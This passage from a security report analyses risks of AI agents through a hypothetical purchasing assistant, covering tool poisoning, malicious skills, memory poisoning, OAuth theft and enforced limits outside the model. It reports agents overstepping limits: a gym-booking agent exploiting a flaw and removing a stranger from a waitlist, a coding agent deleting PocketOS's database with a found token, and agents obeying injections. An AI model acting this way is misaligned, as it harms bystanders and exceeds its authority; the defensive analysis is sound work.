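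These sources are weakest on email, the route that matters most for the purchasing assistant. Anyone can scan public web pages, but only a firm and its mail provider can search its mailboxes. An attacker who wanted Brandt's prices would have little reason to put an injection on a public page when they could email the purchasing team, whose address is on the firm's website. Khodayari's count of 13 is therefore good evidence that data theft through public web pages is still rare, but it is very little help in estimating how often attackers try it by email.

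Victims may not notice a leak either. The price list would still be in the file store, and the assistant might tell the employee only that it had answered the week's enquiries. The attachment would appear in the firm's sent mail if someone thought to look, but after an attack like ShadowLeak, the firm might have no record of its own to check.

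## Tool misuse and excessive authority, with and without an attacker

The purchasing assistant can also do harm when no information leaves the firm and nobody is attacking it. Suppose an employee sees two entries in the supplier database, "Brandt Packaging" and "Brandt Packaging Northern", and asks the assistant to tidy up the duplicates. The entries are for separate companies with separate bank accounts. The assistant copies the first company's details over the second's and reports that the records now match, and the accounts department then pays the wrong company. The assistant used the same tool and credential as it would to obey the false Brandt email, so the database would treat both changes the same way.

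### Tool misuse and excessive agency

Tool misuse means using a permitted tool for a purpose that nobody permitted. The firm let the assistant edit supplier records but never meant it to overwrite one company's bank account with another's. Sotiropoulos (2026), who co-leads OWASP's work on agents, explains in *Agentic Security* that every step can stay "in policy", with a valid tool and the right permissions, and the sequence can still end in deleted or stolen data. Sotiropoulos's example involves an attacker, but Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* also lists ambiguous instructions as a cause.

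How much damage tool misuse can do depends largely on excessive agency, which means that an assistant has more tools, permissions or autonomy than its task requires. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* treats this as a vulnerability "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". The cause might be a prompt injection, a badly worded request or simply a poor model. OWASP divides the excess into three types:

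| Type | OWASP's example | In the purchasing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Too many functions | A tool chosen for reading documents can also change and delete them | The database connector might include a "delete supplier" tool that nobody needs |
| Too many permissions | A tool meant to read a database logs in with an account that can also change it | The token can edit bank details when the job is to update contacts |
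| Too much autonomy | A tool deletes a user's documents without asking for confirmation | The harness changes bank details without waiting for approval |

Removing a function from a tool can leave the matching permission on its credential, and vice versa. If the firm replaced its email tool with a read-only one but kept a token that also allowed sending, any other program that obtained the token could still send email as the purchasing team.

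OWASP's example of how the three types combine is an app that summarises a person's email. The developer picked a plug-in that can also send messages, and a hostile email makes the app forward sensitive emails to the attacker. Any one of three changes would prevent this: using a plug-in that can only read email, using a login that only permits reading, or requiring a person to press "send" on each message.

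Often an assistant has more authority than it needs without anyone having chosen to give it that much. A developer may try out a tool, prefer another and forget to remove the first. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies give the example of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

Excessive agency rose from sixth to third on OWASP's 2026 list, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In the OWASP GenAI Security Project's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury, technology chief of the security company Zenity, called it the risk on which expert judgement and real incidents agree most clearly. Zenity supports the project, so his view isn't neutral.

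### What a valid credential shows

OpenAI's guide describes a case where every technical check passes and the action is still wrong. An agent that processes invoices finds that the firm's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. Invoice processing would stop without the service, so the agent tries to renew the subscription. The vendor is on the approved list and the price is within the agent's payment limit. But renewing the subscription means entering a contract, and the firm had only asked the agent to process invoices.

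OpenAI compares the agent with an employee, who would recognise a new commitment and ask someone, and with conventional software, which would stop because its rules don't cover renewals. Like an employee, the agent can work out that a renewal would help with its task, but it may not recognise that the decision belongs to someone else.

The comparison makes conventional software look slightly better than it is. If the renewal arrived as an ordinary invoice from an approved vendor, a simple program might well pay it. But it would make the same mistake every time, and a programmer could find the faulty rule by reading the code. The agent might renew the subscription this year and ask for permission next year.

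A lower payment limit wouldn't solve the problem, because a subscription can cost less than a routine invoice. The question is whether the agent should be making this kind of commitment at all, whatever the amount.

The payment system can't check that because it never receives the task. When the agent presents its credential, the system establishes which account is making the request (authentication) and looks up what that account may do (authorisation). In most office software, these permissions belong to an account or a role and stay the same from one task to the next. The employee's request remains in the agent's context window, so the payment system receives only an account, a vendor and an amount.

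The same gap allowed the mistake with the two Brandt companies. The employee had only wanted to remove duplicates. The database could check whether the assistant's account was allowed to edit bank details, but not whether the employee wanted them edited. To close the gap, a firm has to limit the assistant's authority to the task or have someone approve actions that go beyond it.

### Reach and blast radius in the purchasing assistant

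OpenAI's guide suggests measuring an agent's reach and effective blast radius as well as its maximum completed effect, which is the worst outcome it can produce before another independent decision is made. Reach means which systems and data are open to the agent, what it can do with them and where it can send things. Effective blast radius is the harm it could still cause with all enforced controls in place. Instructing the assistant to leave bank details alone would not count as an enforced control, because the model might not follow the instruction.

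The purchasing assistant can reach the shared mailbox, the file store, every field of every supplier record and any email address. It cannot reach the payment system, but its actions could still affect payments because the accounts department relies on the bank details in the supplier records.

Suppose the firm pays 60 suppliers an average of £5,000 each every Friday. If the assistant wrote the wrong bank details into all 60 records, the firm could misdirect £300,000 in one afternoon. A clerk in accounts would still have to approve the payments, but that approval is independent only if the clerk checks the bank details against something the assistant could not have changed. Comparing the payment with the supplier record would not reveal the error, because both would contain the same wrong details. Phoning the supplier would be better, unless the clerk took the number from the record's contact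 field, which the assistant can also edit.

The table shows how the other two measures change as the firm adds approvals, assuming that approvers look properly at what they are approving.

| Set-up | Effective blast radius | Maximum completed effect |
|---|---|---|
| No approvals | All supplier payments, and everything the assistant can read | A week's payments sent to the wrong accounts, or a contract emailed to a stranger |
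| A person approves edits to bank details | Everything the assistant can read, and contacts and payment terms in any record | A contract emailed to a stranger |
| A person also approves every email | Contacts and payment terms in any record, if email is the only way out | Wrong contacts and payment terms in all 60 records |

The assistant has almost the same access in the last set-up as in the first. It reads the same contracts and can propose the same edits. A firm that judged the assistant only by its list of connectors would see no difference between a set-up that could lose £300,000 in a week and one that mostly risks errors in the address book.

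Requiring approval for outgoing messages also doesn't control everything an agent does with the data it reads. In OpenAI's example, an agent for customer cases reads sensitive records and drafts a reply, and a person decides whether to send it. By then the agent has already read the records, and it might disclose them by another permitted route.

OWASP classes rate limits and monitoring as measures that can reduce the loss from a mistake without preventing it. If the database accepted only five changes to bank details a day, a fault that began on Wednesday morning could affect no more than 15 records by Friday's payment run. The firm would have £75,000 at risk instead of £300,000, and three days to notice the fault.

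### A minor tool with an agent's authority

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies in four other countries, often called the Five Eyes agencies, use an imaginary procurement agent to show how an attacker could exploit excessive permissions. An organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts so that it can work without interruptions. The organisation reviews these permissions only when it installs the agent. Over time, other agents start relying on the procurement agent's outputs without checking them.

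An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses. This lets the attacker use the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. This is the confused deputy problem again, except that the attacker enters through a tool instead of an email.

The agencies don't specify the tool, but it could be a service that estimates delivery dates. The service can't change anything in the firm by itself, but its answers go into the agent's context window, and an attacker who controls the service can add instructions to them. If the model follows those instructions, the harness carries them out with the agent's credentials. Security reviewers who classed the tool as low-risk because it only returned dates would have checked the tool's permissions but overlooked the agent's.

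The attack would be hard to spot in the audit log, which would show that the procurement agent had approved a payment, as it does every day. A stolen employee login might be noticed if it were used at three in the morning or from another country, but an agent may work at any hour and always from the same servers. An investigator could tell that nobody had wanted the payment only if the log also recorded who had asked for the work and which task the payment served.

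In another of the agencies' scenarios, the attacker is an insider. An organisation has an agent that installs security updates, with permission to write to any file on company devices. An employee outside the IT team asks it to apply a patch and, "while you are at it", clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting logs that might have recorded the employee's activities.

OWASP's remedy for this would be to run each request with the permissions of the person making it. The employee had no right to delete firewall logs, so the agent would have had none either. But an agent could still misuse the permissions a person does have. The remedy wouldn't protect the purchasing team from the false Brandt email, because the employee who triggers that attack may well have permission to edit bank details. Nor would it have helped with the two Brandt companies.

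### Tools that are safe alone

Firms usually approve tools one at a time, but a tool that passes review on its own can still be dangerous when combined with another. The best-known example, which covers only data leaks, is an assistant that can access private data, read untrusted content and send information outside the organisation.

Suppose the purchasing firm sensibly tries to prevent such leaks by letting its assistant send email only to addresses in the supplier database. If the assistant can also edit supplier contacts, it can add a stranger's address to a supplier's record and then send a contract to it. The mail server would allow the message because the address was in the database. The editing tool seems fairly harmless on its own, since a wrong address is easy to correct, but it lets the assistant get around the email restriction.

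Sotiropoulos describes an attack that deletes and leaks data. The agent has a tool that accepts requests in ordinary language, such as a request to clean out old items and provide a summary. An attacker's input makes the agent treat current records as old and delete them. The agent then emails the summary, which includes data from the deleted records, to an outside address. Deleting old records and emailing summaries may both be part of the agent's job.

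OpenAI gives the example of an agent with unrestricted internet access and a shell, a tool that can run any command on a computer. Such an agent can get around higher-level controls. If a firm removed its assistant's "upload file" tool, for instance, the assistant could still upload a file by running a shell command.

The number of combinations grows faster than the number of tools. A set of n tools has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five tools make 10 pairs and 15 make 105, before counting longer chains. Most of these pairs are harmless. A firm can narrow the search for dangerous pairs by sorting its tools by what they do (read private data, take in outside text, change records, send things out) and looking first at pairs in which one tool can alter something that limits another. The contact-editing tool would stand out because the email restriction depends on the contacts it edits.

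Chains can also magnify ordinary errors. In the example of the two Brandt companies, the assistant might also email both suppliers about their "updated" payment details and save a supplier list with the same error in the file store. The error would then be in three places, and restoring the database record would fix only one.

### Misread requests and shortcuts

People often give an assistant less information than it needs, as the employee did with "tidy up the duplicates". A colleague might have known that the Brandt companies were separate, or asked. An assistant can ask too, but if its instructions or training favour finishing the job, it may guess.

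Sometimes an agent understands a request but meets it in a way that defeats its purpose, which researchers call specification gaming. In the agencies' example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime switches off security updates because they require restarts. Similarly, if the firm asked the purchasing assistant to clear a list of supplier records with missing details, it might fill an empty bank-details field with an account number from an old quotation. This would clear the list, but nobody would have confirmed that the account still belonged to the supplier.

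On 10 August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that a man it called Andrew had asked an AI assistant to book his gym classes. He was using OpenClaw, a harness that connects a model to websites, calendars and other services. The model was Anthropic's Claude, according to *AI agent hacks gym booking system while trying to get its user a spot* (Sharma, 2026). The assistant found a flaw in the booking software and used it to reserve classes months earlier than the gym allowed.

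Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked the assistant if it could move him up. It found that the booking system let it cancel other people's places. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* quotes its report to Andrew: "I tested this with the person in waitlist position #1". The test removed that person from the list and moved Andrew up to third. When he told the assistant to undo this, it replied that it couldn't add the person back.

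His question could have been a request for information or an instruction, and the assistant treated it as an instruction. Even so, a person would probably have assumed, without being told, that they should not remove a stranger from the list. The booking system had the same flaw as the database in the earlier examples. It accepted a request from a valid user without checking whether that user had the right to cancel that booking.

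The evidence comes mainly from Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products. Information Age notes that many people online doubted his account for that reason. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published advice on the incident the next day and linked it to specification gaming, but its statement relies on ABC's report and adds no independent confirmation. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Information Age that this could happen with any harness, though the latest models from leading companies would usually refuse to behave this way.

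Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) groups the gym booking with recent break-ins by AI companies' own agents, on the grounds that humans set the goal and the agents improvised the means. The comparison is useful but limited, because the break-ins happened during company tests, while Andrew only wanted to book the gym. Sharma notes that Anthropic has also reported Claude breaking into three real organisations, and that one model uploaded malware that ran on 15 systems before its removal. Information Age reports that a model at Meta similarly hacked another company during testing because a misconfiguration had given it internet access.

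### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, lost its main database in April 2026. This incident is better documented, because both PocketOS and its hosting provider described what happened. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, PocketOS founder Jeremy Crane wrote that an AI coding agent had deleted the live database and all its volume-level backups in a single call. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6.

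According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the trouble began in staging, a separate environment that developers use for testing. A mistake there should not have affected other systems, but the agent found a credential on a developer's machine that gave access to far more than staging. In its notice *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), the hosting provider Railway describes the credential as a long-lived token that covered the whole account.

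The agent used the token to send a delete command directly to Railway's programming interface. On Railway's website, anyone who deleted a volume (a block of storage) had 48 hours to change their mind. The programming interface had no such delay, so the command deleted the volume immediately. The backups were on the same volume as the live data, so they were deleted too.

The deletion took about nine seconds and disrupted the business for 30 hours, according to Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Railway later recovered the data and added the 48-hour delay to its programming interface. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* reports that Railway also planned to reconsider how finely customers could limit a token's permissions.

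All three of OWASP's types of excess contributed to the loss. The agent could send any command to the hosting provider, the token covered the whole account, and nothing required a person to confirm the deletion. Changing any one of these might have saved the database. The agent would still have made its mistake, but it would have received an error message or waited for a person to confirm.

Nobody had deliberately given the agent that token. The agent gained the ability to delete the production database by combining a file on disk with an internet connection, so a list of its approved tools would not have included that ability. In practice, its authority depended on where the firm had left its passwords and keys. The Cambridge software team's policy addresses this danger by requiring staff to treat any credential an agent can reach as disclosed.

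Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. PocketOS had an obvious interest in blaming Railway, as Railway did in blaming the agent. But Abdelwahab, writing on Railway's blog, confirms the main facts: the agent found a long-lived token on disk, and the interface ran the deletion immediately, as it would have for any other program. Railway had designed the interface for scripts that people had written and tested in advance, and it worked as designed.

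Other deletions are less thoroughly documented. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) cite the deletion of a production database by an agent from the coding company Replit. They class it under "rogue agents" rather than tool misuse, which shows that the categories overlap. More recently, TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere* described the loss of hundreds of days of production work.

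There is no good estimate of how often such accidents happen. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Cyera, which sells software for controlling agents, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. It is hard to judge the risk from that count without knowing how many tasks agents completed safely. Firms also have little reason to publicise accidents that they put right.

### Are accidents a security risk?

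There is a reasonable case for treating these accidents as a matter of reliability. An attacker looks for a system's weakest point and tries something else when the first attempt fails, whereas a mistaken assistant does neither. A clearer instruction about duplicates might prevent nearly every accident like the one with the two Brandt companies, but it would do nothing against someone who can rewrite a hostile email until it works. A perfect filter for prompt injections would not have saved PocketOS's database.

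If the purchasing assistant handled 10,000 ordinary requests in testing without a serious mistake, the firm would have good evidence that accidents were rare. It would still know almost nothing about attacks, because nobody making those requests was trying to cause harm. A firm that combined accidents and attacks into a single "AI incident rate" could easily become too confident.

OWASP, by contrast, deliberately defines excessive agency without regard to what caused the malfunction. OpenAI's guide likewise counts both failures and misuse as agent incidents if they led to something unauthorised or plausibly could have. Security staff have long been responsible for keeping data accurate and systems available, as well as for protecting secrets. An accidental deletion damages a firm in much the same way as a deliberate one.

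The gym incident may have been an accident on Andrew's side, but an outsider's program exploited the gym's software, and a stranger lost a place in a class. Niusha Shafiabady, a professor of IT, told Information Age that it was a "textbook alignment failure", but that the "real risk" was the fragile system that the agent exploited. The Australian Signals Directorate advised online services to expect agents to find and exploit such weaknesses at speed and scale.

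For decisions about access, the second view is more convincing. A thief could have used the same token to delete PocketOS's database as the agent that deleted it by mistake, and Railway's 48-hour delay now gives customers a chance to recover in either case. Approvals on bank details would likewise help protect the purchasing firm against both accidents and attacks. The firm should still estimate the likelihood of each separately.

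A firm may not be able to tell at the start of an investigation whether an attacker was involved. Suppose someone in accounts notices on Thursday that Brandt Packaging Northern has new bank details. The log shows that the assistant made the change during an employee's session, but the entry would look the same whether the assistant had misread a request or followed instructions in a hostile email. The firm would need to suspend the assistant's access and hold Friday's payments before it knew which had happened.

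## Risks from connectors, add-ons and stored memory

The firm's IT staff may well have been right to approve the purchasing assistant as a product, but some of the text the model reads comes from the developers of its connectors and from notes it saved in earlier sessions. Employees can also download add-ons for the assistant, or give a different AI tool access to their work accounts. An "approved tools only" clause in the firm's policy covers some of this, depending on what the firm counts as a tool.

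### Hostile tool descriptions

Each connector's developer writes the tool descriptions that the harness puts into the context window, and the firm's employees may never see them. An attacker who controls a connector can put a prompt injection in its tool descriptions. Researchers call this attack tool poisoning.

Suppose the firm adds a free parcel-tracking connector. Its description explains that the tool looks up a parcel by its number, but also includes an instruction to copy every outgoing email to a certain address for delivery records. The next time an employee asks the assistant to write to Brandt, the model may add that address when it calls the ordinary email tool. The parcel tracker never runs, so its log would show nothing. The description is also present in every session, so the assistant doesn't have to come across it in a search, as it would with a hostile email.

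*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this works by adding poisoned tools to the real tools of 45 live MCP servers. It ran 1,348 test cases on 20 model set-ups and counted an attack as successful if the model called a legitimate tool to do what the attacker wanted. The average success rate was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Attacks that changed a detail of something the user had asked for, such as an email's recipient, worked best. Models hardly ever refused, and the highest refusal rate, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was under 3%.

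Those models are now old, and the test recorded the calls they produced without checking whether those calls would have caused harm. But one finding still matters when a firm compares models. When the researchers moved injections from an older benchmark's tool results into tool descriptions, almost none worked. A tool result is the newest text in the context window, while a description is one of many the model read earlier, so an attacker using a description has to say when the instruction applies and give a plausible reason for it. A model's score against hostile emails may therefore be a poor guide to how it handles hostile descriptions.

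Results for newer models are similar. In *ClawGuard*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every attack in three benchmarks of injected web and file content, but attacks in 438 MCPTox cases succeeded 35.6% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 9.6% against Sonnet 4.6. This contrast probably exaggerates the difference, because the web benchmarks use fixed attacks, some of them well known. However, the researchers automatically denied every request for human approval, and a hurried employee might have approved some.

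The most recent test covers more of the software around the model. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) ran 45 attacks on 18 models through 12 set-ups, mostly frameworks (kits developers use to build a harness). Overall, 22.9% of the attacks succeeded. The rate was 0.4% for Claude Fable 5, 12.4% for GPT-5.5 and 49.7% for Amazon's Nova Pro.

An attack usually counted as successful when the model made a tool call containing the attacker's address. Only 12% of the successful attacks verifiably delivered the planted secret to the attacker's server, partly because many of the calls went to dummy tools that could not send anything. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly described the text as a prompt injection and then made the call anyway.

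The choice of framework made much less difference than the choice of model. Nine of the 12 set-ups had attack success rates between 23% and 26%, and none deliberately checked tool descriptions for instructions. One framework did better because it rejected any tool with the same name as an existing one, which happened to block some attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli also tried a simple scanner that looks for suspicious wording. It caught 20 of the 45 attacks and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. The researchers sent five reports of the problem to four vendors, who rejected them all.

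An approved-tools clause helps here if the firm's list includes connectors. The attacker in these tests has to get a malicious connector installed first, which is much harder if the firm allows only connectors from known publishers. If the list includes only the assistant, an employee who adds the parcel tracker has broken no rule. An approved assistant can also come with connectors already turned on. OpenAI says many apps (its name for connectors) are on by default in ChatGPT Business, although administrators can change this.

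### Connectors that change after approval

A connector that is harmless when the firm approves it may become dangerous later. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, calls a deliberate change of this kind a "rug pull". It lists several methods, including replacing a tool's description after a security review and redirecting the connector to another server.

Someone published a connector called "postmark-mcp" on npm, a public collection of software packages, and pretended it came from Postmark, a service that companies use to send email. According to Postmark, the impostor built trust over 15 versions, then released version 1.0.16, which secretly copied users' emails to an outside server. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, dates the discovery to no later than 26 September 2025.

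Reading the code of the fifteenth version would have revealed no backdoor. But checking the publisher would have exposed the package from the start, because Postmark had not released its own connector on npm. An approved list could have prevented this attack if someone had asked Postmark about the package before approving it. The same check would not help if an attacker took over a genuine publisher's account.

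Most changes to connectors have innocent explanations, which makes the bad ones harder to spot. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined the public MCP registry as it stood in August. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed what they advertised, and 40.6% had done so without changing any identifier, for instance by rewriting a description. A smaller group of 370 servers had moved to a different host under the same registry name, which might mean a new hosting contract or a new owner. The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so a firm can't use it to find out whether a connector's tools have changed.

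Even a well-meant update can give an assistant more authority. Desktop Commander is a connector that runs commands on a computer. In version 0.1.34, an agent supplied a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 also let the agent choose the shell, the program that interprets the command. A restriction written for one shell may not block the equivalent command in another. Everything that worked before the update still worked, so an administrator had no particular reason to review the change.

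Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) use this example in *SchemaCaps* to separate two questions that developers often treat as one: whether an update breaks anything and whether it lets the agent do more. They compared 604 releases of 39 MCP servers and found 580 changes to tools' inputs that kept every old call valid. At least 76 of these added or widened an input that affects what the agent acts on, where data goes or how a command runs. A few servers accounted for most of these changes, so the figures do not give a rate for connectors in general.

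They also looked at eight products that use or scan MCP tools. They found no evidence that any of them asks for approval again when a tool starts accepting more inputs, though they could not tell for two of them. If the purchasing assistant's email tool gained a "blind copy" field, the model could probably start using it without anyone at the firm approving it.

An update can also let a connector change data it could previously only read. OpenAI announced in *Updated Box, Notion, Linear, and Dropbox apps* that new versions of these four ChatGPT connectors could do more, including make changes where the service supports it. It advised administrators to review the permissions and said existing connections to three of the four might need reconnecting, which would give someone an opportunity to do so.

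OpenAI also lets administrators decide in advance, for many connectors, whether ChatGPT should enable every action added later, only those that read data, or none. The read-only option would have kept a document-search connector from gaining the ability to edit. Some connectors do not support this setting, so administrators can only control access to the whole connector. For these connectors, an "approved tools" clause protects the firm only as long as the approved connector stays the same.

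### Downloaded skills

A skill is a folder that an assistant uses to do a particular job. Its main file contains instructions in ordinary language, and it may include scripts that the assistant can run. A buyer might download a skill for comparing quotations. Anthropic introduced the format in 2025, and assistants from several other companies now use it.

In coding agents, a skill's scripts typically run on the user's own computer with the user's full permissions. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, found a skill that claimed to be a calculator but contained code giving an attacker remote control of the computer. Other malicious skills use their instructions, rather than code, to get the agent to do the harm itself.

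An add-on's harmful behaviour may not be visible in any one file. *MalSkills* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill for diagnosing remote-access problems. The instructions ask the agent to prepare a bundle of diagnostic files. A settings file adds the user's cloud credentials to the bundle and gives an upload address, and a script sends the bundle to that address. Each step would make sense in a legitimate troubleshooting tool, so a reviewer has to follow the credentials through all three files to see the theft.

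Several teams have searched public collections for malicious skills. Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 among 98,380 in January 2026, or about one in 630. Wang and colleagues later confirmed 400 among 150,108, or about one in 375, in a wider set of seven collections. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) reports a search of 134,934 skills that found 82 hiding a malicious payload behind a legitimate function.

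These counts are probably too low, because the researchers reviewed only the skills their software flagged. The counts also don't show how many people installed each skill, and one malicious skill with thousands of users would matter more than a hundred with none.

A few attackers seem to be responsible for many of the malicious skills. One of them published more than half of the 157 that Liu and colleagues found, mostly by imitating known brands. *MalSkillBench* (2026) reports a similar pattern among 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, a large public collection. Removal helps, and the collections took down all 157 skills after Liu and colleagues reported them. But *Technical Report* (2026), which confirmed 76 malicious skills on ClawHub, reports that attackers republish the same skill under new names, so a list of banned skills soon goes out of date.

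A much larger share of skills are carelessly written rather than malicious. *Agent Skills in the Wild* found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of 31,132 skills collected in December 2025, according to the summary in *SkillProbe* (2026). That figure is not the share of malicious skills because, as Liu and colleagues point out, the method could not distinguish an attack from a developer's mistake.

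A hostile skill is harder for a model to resist than a hostile web page, because a skill is supposed to contain instructions. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, injected web content never worked against GPT-5.4, but injected skill files succeeded in 29.8% of cases. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was only 1.2%.

Some successful attacks involved no suspicious tool call. In one, a document-editing skill included a supposed company policy to delete paragraphs containing words such as "climate" or "diversity". A skill that compares suppliers' quotes could similarly favour one supplier, and the buyer would see only a tidy table with that supplier at the top.

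An approved-tools clause is more useful for skills than for the other risks in this section. The firm loses little by forbidding downloads from public collections, because the purchasing team can do its work without them. But a skill may look to an employee like a template or a set of tips, so someone who would never install an unapproved program might add a text file to an approved assistant without thinking of it as a tool. According to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, skills in ChatGPT can also arrive inside a plugin, a package that may contain connectors too. A firm that approves a plugin should know which skills are in it.

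### Access that employees grant to outside tools

An employee can also connect a work account to an AI tool the firm has never heard of, usually through OAuth. This is a standard way to give one service access to an account on another without sharing the password. For example, the employee clicks "sign in with Google" and sees a consent screen listing the permissions the tool is requesting, such as reading email or editing files. If the employee agrees, Google gives the tool a token that lets it use the account within those permissions, often until someone revokes them, whether or not the employee is at work.

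In April 2026 this kind of access led to a breach at Vercel, which hosts websites and apps for software developers. The AI tool came from Context.ai, whose *Security Update* (2026) gives its own account of the incident. In June 2025, Context.ai had launched an office product for consumers in which AI agents could write documents and take actions in users' other applications. Vercel was not a customer, but at least one Vercel employee appears to have signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions.

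In March 2026, Context.ai found an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment. It brought in the security company CrowdStrike, informed one customer and shut down the consumer product. It did not learn until April, partly from information Vercel supplied, that the intruder had probably also stolen some users' OAuth tokens before the shutdown. One of those tokens appears to have given access to Vercel's email and document system, Google Workspace.

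According to Vercel (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and moved from there into Vercel's internal systems. The attacker read customers' environment variables, the settings an app loads when it runs, which often include passwords and keys. Vercel encrypts these variables, but the attacker could decrypt any that customers had not marked as "sensitive". Vercel first identified a limited group of affected customers and later found a few more. It told customers to replace any exposed keys and closed the incident on 16 October.

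Vercel traces the incident to the compromise of Context.ai, while Context.ai adds that Vercel's own settings seem to have let an employee grant such broad access. The two accounts are compatible, though each company has an obvious interest in its own version. Neither company mentions prompt injection or a misbehaving agent. This was an ordinary theft of credentials, and the AI product mattered because it gave an employee a reason to grant so much access.

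The sign-up would not have broken a typical data-entry rule, because granting access involves no pasting or uploading. An approved-tools clause would have forbidden it, though neither company says whether Vercel had one. But such a clause depends on employees remembering it when the consent screen appears, and the firm may never find out that someone has connected an unapproved app. Context.ai, for example, would not have been on a list of Vercel's suppliers, because Vercel had bought nothing from it. A setting that blocks unapproved apps is more reliable than the clause alone.

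Even if Vercel had reviewed and approved the product in 2025 before letting staff click "Allow All", the intruder could have stolen the same token from the same place. According to Vercel, the wider compromise may have affected hundreds of the tool's users across many organisations. Some of those users may have had their employer's permission to use it. For the purchasing firm, how much access a tool has matters as much as which tool it is. A scheduling assistant that can see only a buyer's calendar would give a thief much less than one that can see the whole mailbox.

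### Stored memory

The purchasing assistant's model selects which notes to save for later sessions after reading text that may include a stranger's email, so an injection in that text can create a note that remains after the task ends. Researchers call this memory poisoning.

Suppose the false Brandt email says only that Brandt's finance team has a new address and that the firm has already verified it. An employee asks for a summary of the week's messages, and the assistant saves the new address as a fact about the supplier. Three weeks later, a message from that address asks the firm to change Brandt's bank details. The assistant now has a saved note that the address belongs to Brandt, and the note no longer looks like something an outsider wrote.

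Stored memory also weakens defences that depend on separate sessions. The firm might follow Meta's Rule of Two by having the assistant read suppliers' emails in one session and edit records in another. If both sessions share a memory, a note saved in the first can carry the attacker's text into the second.

In the best-known research demonstration, an attack called MINJA planted text in agents' memories with a 98.2% success rate, Chu reports, using only ordinary queries. That figure measures how often the text got into memory, which is only the first half of an attack. The attacker didn't need direct access to the stored memory, but did need to be able to talk to the agent, and could affect other people only if they shared that memory. An outsider can't query the purchasing assistant, so they would have to plant the note through an email or a document. MINJA exploits a general way of building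 memory rather than a bug in one product, so no single vendor's patch could fix it.

Shaikh and Montaruli report a lower figure for a different kind of attack. Their memory-poisoning scenarios succeeded in 118 of 1,025 runs, or 11.5%, about half the rate for all their attacks. They counted whether the model made the call the attacker wanted, but did not measure how long the planted text kept working. Chu reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark that tests attacks building up over several sessions, so better evidence may take a while.

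At least one public skill has used a similar trick outside the laboratory. *MalSkillBench* describes a skill, presented as an "Autonomous Digital Sovereign Agent", that includes a script to rewrite the agent's own prompt. Deleting the skill might not restore the original wording. Another malicious skill, "project-init", persists through the agent itself, whereas ordinary malware often adds itself to the computer's start-up programs. Security software may not inspect the agent.

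An approved-tools clause does almost nothing to limit the risks of memory, because memory is part of the approved assistant and employees don't have to install anything to use it. The clause would help only if the firm's approval also specified whether memory should be on, and for which jobs. If the firm later discovers the false Brandt email and deletes it from the mailbox, the note stays in the assistant's memory until someone reads through the memory and removes it.

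## Limits enforced outside the model

Hostile text can reach the purchasing assistant through an email, a tool description or a saved note. To change Brandt's bank details, the attacker still needs the harness to carry out a tool call and the database to accept it, and the firm can set limits at both points. Filters and model training make a harmful call less likely, and a limit outside the model can block the call even if the attack gets the model to request it.

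### Assuming the model can be misled

David C advises designers to ask what an attacker could do with direct access to an assistant's tools, and to assume that a prompt injection could do the same. Protection should therefore come mainly from "deterministic (non-LLM) safeguards", meaning ordinary software that applies the same rule every time. If a firm can't tolerate the remaining risk, the job may not suit a language model.

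OpenAI separates enforced controls, such as a block on unapproved destinations, from advisory checks, such as a second model that reviews each action. It says advisory checks should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI helped to found, recommends limits outside the agent's reasoning loop that nobody can override by manipulating the agent's context. This advice carries some weight because companies that sell these models would gain from telling customers to trust the models.

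A firm can test a proposed limit by asking whether any text in the context window could change it. An instruction never to edit bank details fails this test. A database permission passes, unless the assistant has a tool for changing permissions.

### Least privilege, identity and credentials

Least privilege is the simplest of these limits. A token that can edit only delivery contacts would protect Brandt's bank details, but the assistant could still misuse that access, for instance by saving an attacker's phone number as Brandt's delivery contact.

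David C passes on a stricter rule from an online discussion, that a model reading someone's text should have only that person's privileges. Under this rule, after reading an email from Brandt, the purchasing assistant could do only what Brandt can, so it couldn't even update the delivery contact. The rule is safe and easy to remember, but it would prevent most of what the firm bought the assistant to do.

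The access an assistant needs also changes from task to task. The Frontier Model Forum suggests granting a permission when a task needs it and revoking it straight afterwards, but notes that this is awkward for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from an inbox every day.

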